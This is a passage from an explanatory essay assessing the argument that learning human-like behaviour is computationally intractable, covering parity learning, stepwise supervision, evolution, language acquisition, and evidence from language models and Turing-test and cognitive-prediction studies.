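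Other results had already weakened the case for the method. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version of the conjecture for slower algorithms, and *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) found that the method makes the wrong prediction for one problem, finding a pattern in partly corrupted data.

None of this yields a faster way to find planted cliques. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (October 2026) still uses the conjecture as a working hypothesis for problems with planted structure. It finds that a natural way of converting the counterexamples into such problems yields only problems that are easy for a very simple statistic or impossible for any method. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) suggests that where an algebraic trick beats the low-degree prediction, the prediction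 may still mark a more meaningful, "robust" limit. That seems reasonable for data about people, which are noisy and unlikely to follow an exact algebraic formula.

### Long plateaus in training

Barak and colleagues trained neural networks on hidden parities, with nothing in the setup to indicate that only a few bits mattered. The inputs had 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant, so there were at most 27,405 possible rules. They tried 15 network designs, including one with a single unit. With a suitable learning rate, every design reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs.

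For most of training, the networks typically did no better than guessing, and then the error fell abruptly. The timing does not fit a random search that eventually gets lucky, because such a search sometimes succeeds almost at once, and none of a million runs finished much earlier than the typical run. The time needed also depended mainly on the initial weights, and very little on which examples the network received. Barak and colleagues proved that the gradient slightly favours the relevant bits from the start. The corresponding weights grow steadily, but the error doesn't fall until they are large enough to act together.

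A flat error curve is therefore weak evidence that a network will never learn a task. But the plateaus in these experiments lengthened rapidly as the number of relevant bits grew, roughly as expected from statistical queries, and they lengthened even faster for longer inputs. Staircase functions avoid this growth because each relevant input the network finds reduces the error.

### Showing the steps

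Suppose each example also shows how to work out the label. The first step takes two of the relevant bits and gives 1 if exactly one of them is a 1. Later steps combine further bits and earlier results in the same way, until the ninth step gives the label. To learn the first step, the learner has to find which two of the 100 bits produce the stated result, out of 4,950 possible pairs. The last step can also use the eight earlier results, which raises the number of pairs to 5,778. All nine steps together require at most 48,234 checks instead of 17 trillion. Noise is also much less harmful. Even if a tenth of the stated results are wrong, the correct pair at each step matches at least 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for any other pair.

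Wies, Levine and Shashua proved a general version of this result in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022). If the training data include enough intermediate results, a simple recurrent network (one that reads its input piece by piece) can learn any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. These functions include pseudorandom ones, which cannot be learned from inputs and answers alone. Eran Malach proved in 2023 that even very simple models that predict the next token can learn these functions when the training text contains suitable steps.

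During training, the network builds on correct intermediate results, but in use it has to rely on its own results, which may be wrong. Wies and colleagues show that the final error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, so nine steps that are each wrong 1% of the time give a final error rate of at most 9%. They also cite an experiment on adding eight-digit numbers, in which writing out the intermediate calculations raised a model's accuracy from about 35% to over 99%.

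Kim and Suzuki studied a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In theory, it can learn any parity in a single update of its weights if the examples include correct steps. Their experiments used 100,000 examples of 64-bit inputs, with up to 32 relevant bits. With 32 relevant bits, a network trained only on final answers made no progress, while one given the correct steps solved the problem. A network that had to use its own intermediate results during training failed because early mistakes corrupted the later steps. It succeeded when a filter held back each level of the calculation until the level below was reliable, which let it learn the levels in order.

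The finished network does not have to write the steps out. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues trained a network to compute the parity of 12 bits out of 25, with a tenth of the labels wrong. They supplied partial results as hints and withdrew them one at a time. By the end, the network computed the answer directly from the 25 bits, which it could not learn to do without the hints. In related experiments with transformers, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of input fell as the researchers removed more steps.

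The original learning problem is as hard as before. The steps help because they reveal which bits are relevant, so they have to come from a person or system that already knows the rule.

### Asking questions

A learner that can choose its own inputs doesn't need to see the steps. For a parity without noise, it can ask for the label of any 100-bit string, then flip one bit at a time and ask again. The label changes exactly when the flipped bit is relevant, so 101 questions are enough. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, the learner can repeat each comparison on 50 different strings and take the majority. That takes 10,000 questions and identifies all the relevant bits with probability above 99%.

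Dana Angluin showed in 1987 how to learn finite automata in this way. Kearns and Valiant proved that learning them from random examples alone would break RSA. In Angluin's algorithm, the learner asks a teacher whether the automaton accepts particular strings. It treats two beginnings of a string as leading to the same internal state until it finds an ending that the automaton accepts after one beginning but not the other. When the answers fit together into an automaton, the learner proposes it and asks for a counterexample. Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so an automaton with 50 states takes at most 50 proposals. If the teacher can't provide counterexamples, the learner can look for them by testing each proposal on random samples.

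Questions help in other settings too. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) considers learners that may decline to answer on inputs unlike their training data. It proves a hardness result for single threshold units and shows that questions remove the difficulty. But questions do not help with a pseudorandom function, which is by definition unpredictable even to someone who can choose the inputs.

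AI-by-Learning allows only random samples of behaviour. Real developers also have sources of information that Dr. Ingenia lacks. They can ask people chosen questions, pay experts to explain their answers, and let a system run programs to see what happens. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real task must be at least as hard as the idealised one, but their comparison leaves out these sources.

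### Choosing the examples

Changing the distribution of random examples can help almost as much as asking questions. Suppose each of the 100 bits is a 1 with probability 1%. About 37% of the strings then contain exactly one 1, and the label of such a string shows whether that bit is relevant. Around 2,500 clean examples give a 99% chance that every bit is the only 1 in at least one string. Choosing this distribution does not require knowing the hidden rule.

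Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, prove that a mixture of biased and ordinary random examples makes noisy parities learnable in polynomial time. They also trained a standard two-layer network on a parity of 25 bits out of 50, for which there are about 10¹⁴ possible rules. In half the training examples, each bit had a 98% chance of taking the same fixed value, and the other half were uniformly random. The network learned to predict labels for uniformly random strings, even when up to 5% of the training labels were wrong. It failed when trained on either kind of example alone. The biased examples in effect turn the parity into a staircase, because they make each relevant bit visibly correlate with the label.

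Standard learning theory assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that using the same distribution can be a disadvantage even for a learner using the best possible method, because some classes of rules are learnable only when the two distributions differ. Medvedev and colleagues suggest that the search for good training distributions accounts for much of the progress in machine learning. But if cryptography is secure, no training distribution chosen without knowing the rule makes every small circuit learnable.

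A similar effect occurs when a system is rewarded for correct final answers and has to discover the steps itself. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyzes this kind of training and finds that the training signal from hard examples shrinks exponentially with problem size. A model can still learn to reason if the data also contain enough easy examples, whose short solutions it can find first.

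### What human text records

A language model trained on textbooks, proofs and computer code has to predict each intermediate step from the text before it, so it receives the kind of supervision that Wies and colleagues analyse.

Writers usually skip steps they consider obvious. In the parity example, suppose the text gives only one partial result, after five of the ten relevant bits. The learner then has to find two groups of five, which takes about 133 million checks. This is far more than 48,234 but only about one in 130,000 of the original 17 trillion. Incomplete explanations can therefore be enough, as long as they don't skip too many steps at once.

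The written steps also do not have to match what happened in the author's brain. Any sequence of easy steps that leads to the right answer makes the task learnable. This helps less if the system is supposed to reproduce human behaviour in detail, because different steps may lead to different mistakes.

People learn some skills as explicit steps before they can perform them without thinking. Tsilivis and colleagues give the example of driving, which an instructor breaks down into pedals, gears and steering before it becomes automatic. Mental arithmetic and touch-typing are similar. Manuals and lessons record the steps even though experienced people no longer notice them.

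Other skills never pass through such a stage. People recognise faces, keep their balance and hear that a sentence in their native language sounds wrong, but most cannot explain how, so text is unlikely to contain the steps. That does not necessarily make these skills hard to learn, because steps are essential only when partial progress goes unrewarded. Neural networks learned to recognise objects from labelled photographs alone, without anyone writing down how human vision works.

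The intractability argument would be strongest for a skill whose steps are not written down, for which a partly correct rule is no better than guessing, and for which experiments are no help. Judging which research question will prove important, or whom to trust with a large sum of money, does not meet the second condition. People struggle to explain these judgements, and the results can take years to appear, but rough rules of thumb, such as checking whether someone has repaid earlier loans, already improve on guessing, whereas in a parity nine of the ten relevant bits are useless without the last.

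## What human learners show

People acquire all the skills in dispute, including those whose steps nobody has written down. Critics of the intractability argument often treat this as an existence proof, which has three premises:

1. Human learning is a form of computation.
2. People acquire human cognition by learning.
3. They do so with limited time, data and energy.

It follows that at least one learner can feasibly acquire human cognition.

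Van Rooij and colleagues grant the first premise. The limits in the third premise are modest. Researchers commonly estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 12. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it uses about 3,200 kilowatt-hours in 18 years, less than an average American home uses in four months.

People only deal with situations of limited complexity, so their success doesn't prove that learning stays tractable as situations get longer. But it does count against the claim that human-like AI would take astronomical resources, unless children solve an easier problem than engineers do or start with something engineers can't obtain.

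### A child's task and an engineer's

In 2008 van Rooij defended the "tractable cognition thesis", which holds that the mind can compute only functions that are tractable. She favoured a version that lets computing time grow exponentially in some quantity, as long as that quantity stays small in real life. Suppose a decision takes 2ᵏ × n steps, where n is the number of facts in the situation and k is the number of conflicting goals. With 1,000 facts and ten goals, the decision takes about a million steps.

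The Ingenia Theorem is compatible with this thesis because it is about how hard it is to find a program, rather than to run it. But van Rooij and colleagues also list learning among the capacities that psychologists should explain. If the thesis covers learning, then whatever children compute as they grow up is tractable, so they cannot be solving AI-by-Learning in its general form.

Human learners' task differs from AI-by-Learning, the problem of finding a program that matches given records of behaviour. A child acquires one mind, and nobody specifies in advance which one, so a girl who grows up with different opinions from her parents has not failed to learn. Children can also ask questions and try things out, and their way of learning doesn't have to work on encrypted data.

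The difference between the tasks is smaller for language. To speak Dutch, a child has to match the conventions of a particular community, largely from examples of what other people say. An adult also meets the formal standard of AI-by-Learning almost automatically when the data come from people in general, because any behaviour that humans might display counts. A machine that developed as a child does would meet it too, even if its learning method failed on most other distributions. So the difference between the tasks explains how children can succeed although the theorem is true, but it gives no reason to think that a machine could not succeed in the same way.

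### What evolution could pass on

A more serious objection is that children get a head start from evolution, which may have done most of the search and left each child to fill in the details. A neural network, by contrast, starts with random weights.

The genome limits how much evolution can have passed on. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each one of four kinds, so each carries two bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. A language model with a trillion 16-bit weights is more than 2,500 times as large. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, or about 16,000 for every bit in the genome, so the genome can't specify them one by one. The genome can hold general instructions for building a brain, some specific reflexes, and an inductive bias that makes certain things easy to learn.

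This reduces the amount of innate knowledge that an engineer would have to replace, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is easy to find. A 128-bit encryption key is tiny, but guessing it is infeasible. Biologists have sequenced the whole human genome, but nobody can work out from the sequence how the finished brain learns.

Evolution cannot have found the genome by blind guessing either. By one estimate, up to 10⁴⁰ cells have lived on Earth. If each had been an independent random guess, together they would probably have found a specific string of at most about 133 bits. Natural selection must have built on partial successes, as a learner does with a staircase function. Before they wrote about AI, van Rooij and several colleagues had studied whether natural selection could do this feasibly.

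### Whether adaptation is itself intractable

In *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) examined the theory that people get by on simple rules of thumb, such as trusting those who smile or betting on the tennis player they have heard of. In this theory, evolution and learning have given people a "toolbox" of such rules and a way of choosing between them. Each rule is easy to apply, but Rich and colleagues asked how hard it is to find a good toolbox.

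In the model, a situation is a list of events that are present or absent, and each situation has some satisfactory actions. A toolbox's quality is the proportion of situations in which it selects a satisfactory action. With ten actions and ten events, there are 4.3 × 10⁴⁵ possible toolboxes. With 40 events there are 6 × 10⁸⁶, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe.

A search with many candidates isn't necessarily hard, so Rich and colleagues gave a reduction from Dominating Set, an NP-hard problem. An example of Dominating Set is placing a limited number of fire stations so that every village has one or is next to a village that does. Choosing a few cues that together handle every situation is a similar problem. Finding a good toolbox is NP-hard for any required quality above zero, even when one is certain to exist.

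Adapting the toolbox is hard even if the environment changes by only one event, situation or action at a time. A fast method for adjusting the toolbox after each change could also build one for any environment from scratch, by adding the environment's parts one by one and adjusting after each. No fast method can do that unless P = NP, so the adjustments must be hard too. A small change in the environment can require a complete reorganisation of the toolbox, and a process that only makes small improvements may get stuck.

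*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, which Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) published a year later, extends the result to two other theories. One describes the mind as a collection of specialised modules, and the other as making the best use of limited computing resources. Both make thinking easy by assuming that evolution has already found a good design, but finding that design is NP-hard. A mind that considers every option and picks the best is tractable to evolve, because the program for an exhaustive search is short. But such a mind would take far too long to decide anything, so the intractability moves from evolution to thought.

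These theorems have the same limitation as the Ingenia Theorem. They show that no feasible process adapts to every possible environment, including those that encode puzzles about fire stations. Rich and colleagues accept in the 2019 paper that the hard cases may never arise in practice. They see this as a reason to identify the conditions that make adaptation feasible, and they say their results leave the toolbox theory incomplete rather than refuted. In 2020 they speculated that the world must be somehow "friendly" to cognition, and perhaps to evolution.

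This work shares three of its four authors with the 2024 paper on AI. When critics of that paper say that natural data have helpful structure, they mean something very close to a friendly world. If the environments in which people evolved were easy cases of a hard problem, human behaviour may be an easy case of AI-by-Learning.

Evolution produced human learners, but engineers may find it harder to produce something comparable. Natural selection had billions of years and tested organisms by whether they survived. Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that simulating all the nervous systems in evolutionary history would take around 10⁴¹ operations. According to Kaplan's disclosure for Anthropic, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so repeating evolution in full would take at least a million billion times as much computation as training one of them. Developers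 therefore need a much shorter route to a good starting point, and evolution's success does not guarantee that one exists.

### Evolution as a restricted kind of learning

Leslie Valiant, who defined PAC learning, proposed in 2009 that evolution is a weaker form of it. In his model, an organism follows a rule, and its fitness depends on how often that rule agrees with an ideal one in the situations it meets. In each generation, selection compares a polynomial number of mutants and favours those that do measurably better. A class of rules is evolvable if this process comes close to the ideal rule within a polynomial number of generations, whichever rule in the class is ideal.

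Suppose an animal eats a plant only if three particular features out of 20 are present. A mutation can drop one of the three conditions, add one of the other 17, or swap one for another, which gives 3 + 17 + 51 = 71 possible mutants. Valiant proved that such mutations are enough to evolve any rule of this form when features occur independently and half the time. Par

ity rules, which depend on whether an odd or even number of certain features are present, are not evolvable, because a partly correct parity rule is no fitter than a random guess.

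Valiant also showed that any evolvable class of functions is learnable from statistical queries, the averages over examples that many standard learning methods use. This weakens the objection that evolution did the hardest part of producing human intelligence. If natural selection produced the human brain in a feasible number of steps, a learner with the same feedback could feasibly find it too. But developers lack that feedback, since text records what people did, not how their ancestors' brains affected survival.

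Artem Kaznatcheev's 2019 results on how far evolution can get are less encouraging. He studied how long a population takes to reach a local peak, meaning a genome that no single mutation would improve. On some fitness landscapes, a population that always takes the best available mutation needs exponentially many steps to reach the peak. On others, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no evolutionary process can reach a peak in polynomial time.

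A population on such a landscape can keep improving indefinitely without reaching a fitness peak. Kaznatcheev's hardness results are therefore compatible with evolution producing very capable animals, since animals only have to be better than their rivals. The theorems about toolboxes are stronger, because they rule out guaranteeing even minimal quality.

### Guerzhoy's dilemma

Guerzhoy argues that because evolution produced people, sceptics who believe the mind is physical must accept either that P = NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He prefers the first option because some theorists, though not many, doubt that P ≠ NP. He concludes that sceptics who assume P ≠ NP may be begging the question.

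If P = NP, a fast algorithm for NP-hard problems exists. But for the first option to explain human evolution, natural processes would also have to carry out such an algorithm. Programmers have imitated natural selection on computers for decades, and their programs show no sign of solving NP-hard problems quickly in general.

A sceptic can avoid both options by saying that the general problem is intractable but evolution faced an easy instance of it. Guerzhoy makes the same kind of point against the Ingenia Theorem with his example of an easy logical formula. This is the sceptic's most plausible reply, but it undermines the conclusion about AI. If producing a human mind was an easy instance for evolution, a theorem about the general problem does not show that it is hard for engineers.

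The remaining possibility is that we exist because of extraordinary luck. Guerzhoy mentions that an observer-selection effect might explain this. However rarely intelligent life appears, anyone who asks about its origins will find that it appeared where they are, so our existence is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

Rich and colleagues reject luck as an explanation in their 2019 paper. Anyone who saw a coin land tails 100 times in a row would check whether it had two tails before concluding that it was a fair coin and the run was luck. They add that a single fluke would not be enough, because the toolbox would need another each time the environment changed.

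Observer selection partly answers the first point, since nobody would exist to examine the coin if it had landed heads. But this explanation requires an enormous number of attempts. The observable universe contains at most about 10²⁴ stars, so with one attempt per star, we should expect a success only if the odds were better than about one in 2⁸⁰. Getting several hundred bits right by chance would require a universe vastly larger than the part we can see.

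In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observer selection cannot explain intelligence in species that are not our ancestors. Crows and octopuses solve unfamiliar problems, and the octopus lineage separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. If flexible problem-solving required astronomical luck, it should not have appeared several times on one planet. This evidence does not cover the last step, from the abilities of other apes to human language, which as far as anyone knows happened only once.

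Observer selection cannot explain children's success at learning. About 130 million children are born each year, and nearly all of them learn a language. Even if the human genome took a lot of luck to evolve, learning from that starting point is reliably feasible.

### Whether language is learnable from examples

Some linguists have argued that children must start out knowing much of the grammar, because what they hear is not enough to teach it. The best-known mathematical support for this view is a theorem E. Mark Gold published in 1967.

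Gold's learner hears one grammatical sentence after another and guesses the language after each. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right language and never change again. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

Suppose an infinite language consists of "good", "very good", "very very good" and so on. A speaker repeats "good" until the learner guesses that this is the only sentence. The learner must guess this eventually, because it must also be able to learn the language that contains only "good". The speaker then adds "very good" and repeats the two sentences until the learner guesses that there are exactly two, and continues in the same way. Every sentence of the infinite language eventually appears, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

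Gold's theorem limits what a learner can infer from evidence, even with unlimited computing time. It depends on the speaker ordering sentences to mislead the learner, which parents do not do. Gold suggested that children might receive hidden corrections, that the class of possible human languages might be much smaller than assumed, or that speech might not arrive in arbitrary order.

Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi followed up the last of these possibilities in 2007. They assumed that some computable random process generates the sentences a child hears. Their ideal learner considers every program that might be this process, gives more weight to shorter ones, and predicts the text bit by bit. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the process. The expected total of the learner's squared errors, however long the text, is then at most

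(ln 2 / 2) × K

Suppose this program is 10 megabytes, or 80 million bits. The total squared error is then at most about 28 million. A hundred million words of plain text is about 4.8 billion bits, so the average squared error is below 0.006, and the predicted probability of the next bit is typically within about 0.08 of the true one. The learner reaches this accuracy without corrections or innate grammar.

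It cannot be built, though, because no computer can consider every program. Chater and Vitányi answered the claim that children have too little evidence, but not the claim that finding the grammar takes too much computation. The example of the 1,000-bit programs shows the same gap between having enough evidence and being able to do the computation.

Noam Chomsky's argument from the "poverty of the stimulus" is more specific. English speakers turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into the question "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A child who had heard only short sentences might conclude that the rule is to move the first "is" to the front, which would give "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children hardly ever make this mistake. Chomsky argued that because they rarely hear sentences that would show that the simpler rule is wrong, they must be born with a preference for rules based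 on grammatical structure rather than word order.

Researchers can use neural networks to test whether such a preference has to be specific to language. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe two such experiments. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned an incorrect rule based on word order. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the structural rule. Futrell and Mahowald relate this to Bayesian learning from indirect evidence, in which other kinds of sentences can favour a structural grammar even if the learner never sees the decisive questions. They also caution that language models do not always generalise as people seem to.

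### Training on a child's share of words

Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly 10,000 times the number of words a child hears, so large language models are poor evidence about what can be learned from the amount of data a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller category. Much of the standard training text is transcribed speech and material for children.

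One of its tests presents pairs of sentences, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and checks whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, chose correctly about 86% of the time after training on 100 million words and about 81% after 10 million. Individual people agree with the intended answers about 89% of the time.

These models begin with random weights and a general-purpose design that takes at most a few thousand lines of code, far less information than the genome holds. Their scores are good evidence that a learner can pick up most of the grammar on this test without an innate grammar or an astronomical amount of computation. Engineers did search for the design through years of trial and error, but that search took far less time and computation than evolution.

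The contest differs from childhood in other ways. Entrants trained the winning models on the same text many times, and the organisers found in 2024 that scores rose strongly with training computation, so entrants were partly making up for scarce data with extra processing. The organisers limited training to ten passes through the data for the 2025 round. Attempts to imitate childhood by training on simple sentences before harder ones mostly brought little benefit in 2023.

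Children also learn more than grammar. On a test of basic knowledge about objects, space and social situations, GPT-BERT scored under 60% after training on 100 million words, where guessing gives 50%. A 12-year-old who has heard the same number of words has also spent years handling objects and watching people, which the word count doesn't include.

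## What language models show

Language models learn from human-written text, an enormous record of human behaviour, so they are an obvious source of evidence about whether machines can learn to behave like people. Experiments can provide evidence about whether the Ingenia Theorem applies to human behaviour, though they cannot refute the theorem itself, which is mathematical. They can also bear on van Rooij and colleagues' prediction that real systems will be "wrong in exponentially many situations" and will fail rigorous tests of human-likeness.

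A machine can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be right almost always. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible situations of 1,000 bits, so a machine that errs on one in a billion of them is wrong in about 10²⁹² situations. Van Rooij and colleagues clearly mean something stronger than this literal claim, since they also write that AI will be "off by light-years".

Failing a rigorous test can also mean very little, because a machine can fail while performing far above the standard in the theorem. Suppose people always give an acceptable reply to some type of question, and a machine does so 99% of the time. A tester who collects 300 replies has a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake and correctly concluding that the machine differs from people. If a machine passes, a defender of the argument can say that the test was not critical enough, and then no result could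 count against the prediction. A fair test needs a passing score that both sides accept in advance.

### The theorem's own standard

The theorem requires a program to behave acceptably more often than random choice would, by a non-negligible margin. Next-token prediction offers a simple check, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the behaviour. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random guess matches the writer's choice 0.001% of the time.

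*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) measured how often models and people correctly guess the next token on web pages. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a random guess is right 0.002% of the time. GPT-3, a model from 2020, was right 56% of the time, or 28,000 times as often as chance. Sixty people given the same task were right 29% of the time, and a model with only 125 million weights did better than all of them.

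The formal standard accepts any token a person might have used, so GPT-3 succeeds at least 56% of the time. Chance is also higher by this standard, because it is the share of the vocabulary that people might use at that point. If people might use 1,000 of the 50,000 tokens, chance is 2%. GPT-3 would fail to beat chance only if people might use more than 28,000 tokens at a typical point in a text.

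Longer behaviours make the standard easier to meet. Suppose the machine has to write a reply of 100 tokens, and people might use any of 1,000 tokens at each step. Tokens chosen at random would form an acceptable reply with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁰. A chatbot that writes one acceptable reply in 1,000 attempts would still be well above chance.

Defenders of the theorem can answer that it concerns what happens as n, the length of the situations, grows. The margin over chance has to stay above 1/nᵈ "for sufficiently large n", and no finite set of measurements can establish that. A machine could do well on every situation up to a trillion bits long and fail on all longer ones. This answer protects the theorem, but it also means that no prediction about existing systems follows from it, because people use those systems only in situations of limited length.

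Van Rooij and colleagues do make such predictions, because they place the complexity of real life in the range where learning becomes infeasible. If they are right, a model's advantage over chance should shrink as situations approach that complexity. In written text, longer situations often make prediction easier. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) describes how a model can use a word from thousands of words earlier to predict the same word when it recurs, which human readers do much less reliably.

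Defenders could also answer that text is a small and unusually orderly part of what people do. That is true, and their claim is testable if they say which situations they mean, how to encode them, and how to sample them. Without those details, they can respond to each success by pointing to situations that nobody has tested.

### Five minutes of conversation

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each judge messaged a person and a machine at once, on a split screen, for up to five minutes. After exclusions, the study included 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

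| Machine | How often judges took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a persona | 21% |

The persona was an instruction to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts and seven models. ELIZA's low score shows that the judges were not simply guessing.

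Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly call this test lenient. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, although they were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Guerzhoy's extended version, in which experts may probe a system's knowledge in any context, is much harder.

A score of 73% also shows that the imitation was imperfect, since judges would choose a machine indistinguishable from a person only half the time. These judges did detect a difference between GPT-4.5 and the human participants, but they usually took the machine for the human. Reversing all their verdicts would have correctly identified the machine in 73% of games. The result is still hard to reconcile with the claim that such systems behave barely more like people than random choice does, since judges would have identified random strings of characters from the first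 message.

### Predicting choices in experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, came closer to testing AI-by-Learning directly. They collected 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychological experiments, and described each experiment in words. They then trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict the choices, and named the result Centaur. The training added new weights equal to 0.15% of the original number and took about five days on a single graphics processor, though Meta had already used far more computation to train the original model.

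In many of these experiments, a person might choose either of two options. The theorem's standard counts both as successes, so it can't distinguish a good model from a bad one. Binz and colleagues used a more demanding measure, the probability that the model gave to each participant's choice. They tested Centaur on the 10% of participants whose data they had left out of training. Its average loss was 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64%. The figure was 57% for specialised models that psychologists designed for particular experiments, and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

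Centaur also made useful predictions when the experiments changed. Its training data included a task about spaceships searching for treasure, and it could predict choices in a version about magic carpets. When people chose among three slot machines with unknown payouts, its loss was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for a specialised model.

Centaur did less well on logical reasoning, which the training data left out entirely. Its loss was 1.65, better than Llama's 1.92. The questions came from a law school admission test that normally offers five options. If the experiment also offered five, giving each option a probability of 20% would have given a slightly better loss of 1.61.

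Binz and colleagues also ran some experiments in which Centaur responded to its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In a task with two slot machines, it scored an average of 54.1 points, while people scored 52.8. In another task, which involved predicting what other players would do, Centaur was right 64% of the time about human players and 35% of the time about an artificial one. People had also predicted human players more accurately than the artificial one.

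Critics mainly object to treating Centaur as a model of the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) call it a model of behaviour without cognition because it specifies no mental mechanisms. A theory of memory rules out some results, such as memories becoming easier to recall over time, but Centaur could learn to predict such data too. Orr and colleagues also point out that many participants saw pictures and responded under time pressure, whereas Centaur was given a written description. Nobody had tested people on the written versions for comparison.

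In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested other language models on one of Centaur's main tasks, which involves planning two linked choices. These models had no special training on the task and received only a description of its structure. They predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that a good match with human behaviour is not evidence that a system works as people do.

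This is a strong argument against using Centaur to explain cognition, and van Rooij and colleagues make a similar point about sorting algorithms. But AI-by-Learning requires only that a system match human behaviour, by any mechanism. If several models can predict human choices without special training, that part of human behaviour is easier to learn than Centaur's success alone would suggest. The criticism therefore supports the view that AI systems explain the mind poorly, but weakens the view that they cannot approximate what people do.

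### When the benchmark overestimates people

Van Rooij and colleagues cite an early version of a study by Vittoria Dentella and colleagues as a case where rigorous testing dispelled an impression of human ability. The version published in 2024 asked people and language models short questions about who did what to whom. In one item, Mary kisses Cleo and Alice, and the question is whether anyone kissed Mary, with "no" as the expected answer. People gave the expected answers about 90% of the time and outperformed all the models.

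*A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with 120 new participants. People who could look back at the statements while answering were right 85% of the time, compared with 73% for those who saw the question only after the statements had disappeared, as in conversation. Two of the models in the original study, Falcon and GPT-4, had scored above 73%. The newer models o1-mini and GPT-5 did better than people in both conditions.

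People and the weaker models also tended to make mistakes on the same questions. Four in ten questions involved actions that people usually return, such as kissing or hugging, and both groups often assumed that the action had been returned. Rakshit and colleagues asked 350 people to reassess the models' longer written answers. Of 840 answers, the new judges accepted 191 that the original researchers had marked wrong and rejected 54 that the researchers had marked right.

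The original comparison tested for human-level performance by measuring agreement with an answer key. A machine that gets every item right is better than people at the task but less like them, because people make characteristic mistakes. A test of human-likeness would have to reward a machine for making those mistakes about as often as people do.

Reading experiments show that language models can become less human-like as their performance improves. People slow down at words they do not expect, so a good model of a human reader should assign low probability to the same words. According to Oh and Linzen, improvements in word prediction used to make language models better at explaining reading times, but from about 2022 further improvements made them worse at it.

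They attribute this to memory. A model trained on trillions of words can easily predict "Tupelo" as Elvis Presley's birthplace, which many readers don't know. Models also have almost perfect access to everything earlier in the text. Readers stumble over "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, but the models predict only mild difficulty, possibly because they can keep both interpretations available. Models also differ from people in how they complete sentences. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) notes that it is still unclear which features of a model bring its choices closer to people's.

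These differences are measurable, as van Rooij and colleagues predicted, but intractability does not explain them. If a shortage of computation caused them, more resources should bring a model closer to human readers. But Oh and Linzen report that models match human reading times better with less training data or limited access to earlier words.

### Human-level performance in late 2026

Developers mostly aim for systems that perform well, whether or not they resemble people. In mathematics, these systems have gone beyond what any person had achieved. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It also mentions a reported formalisation, in the proof checker Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about the distribution of prime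 numbers.

Progress has been fast in other areas too. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its interactive reasoning tasks, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. In forecasting, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. In software, AI agents often complete tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. They are less dependable when judged by whether a project's maintainer would accept their work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that applies this stricter standard.

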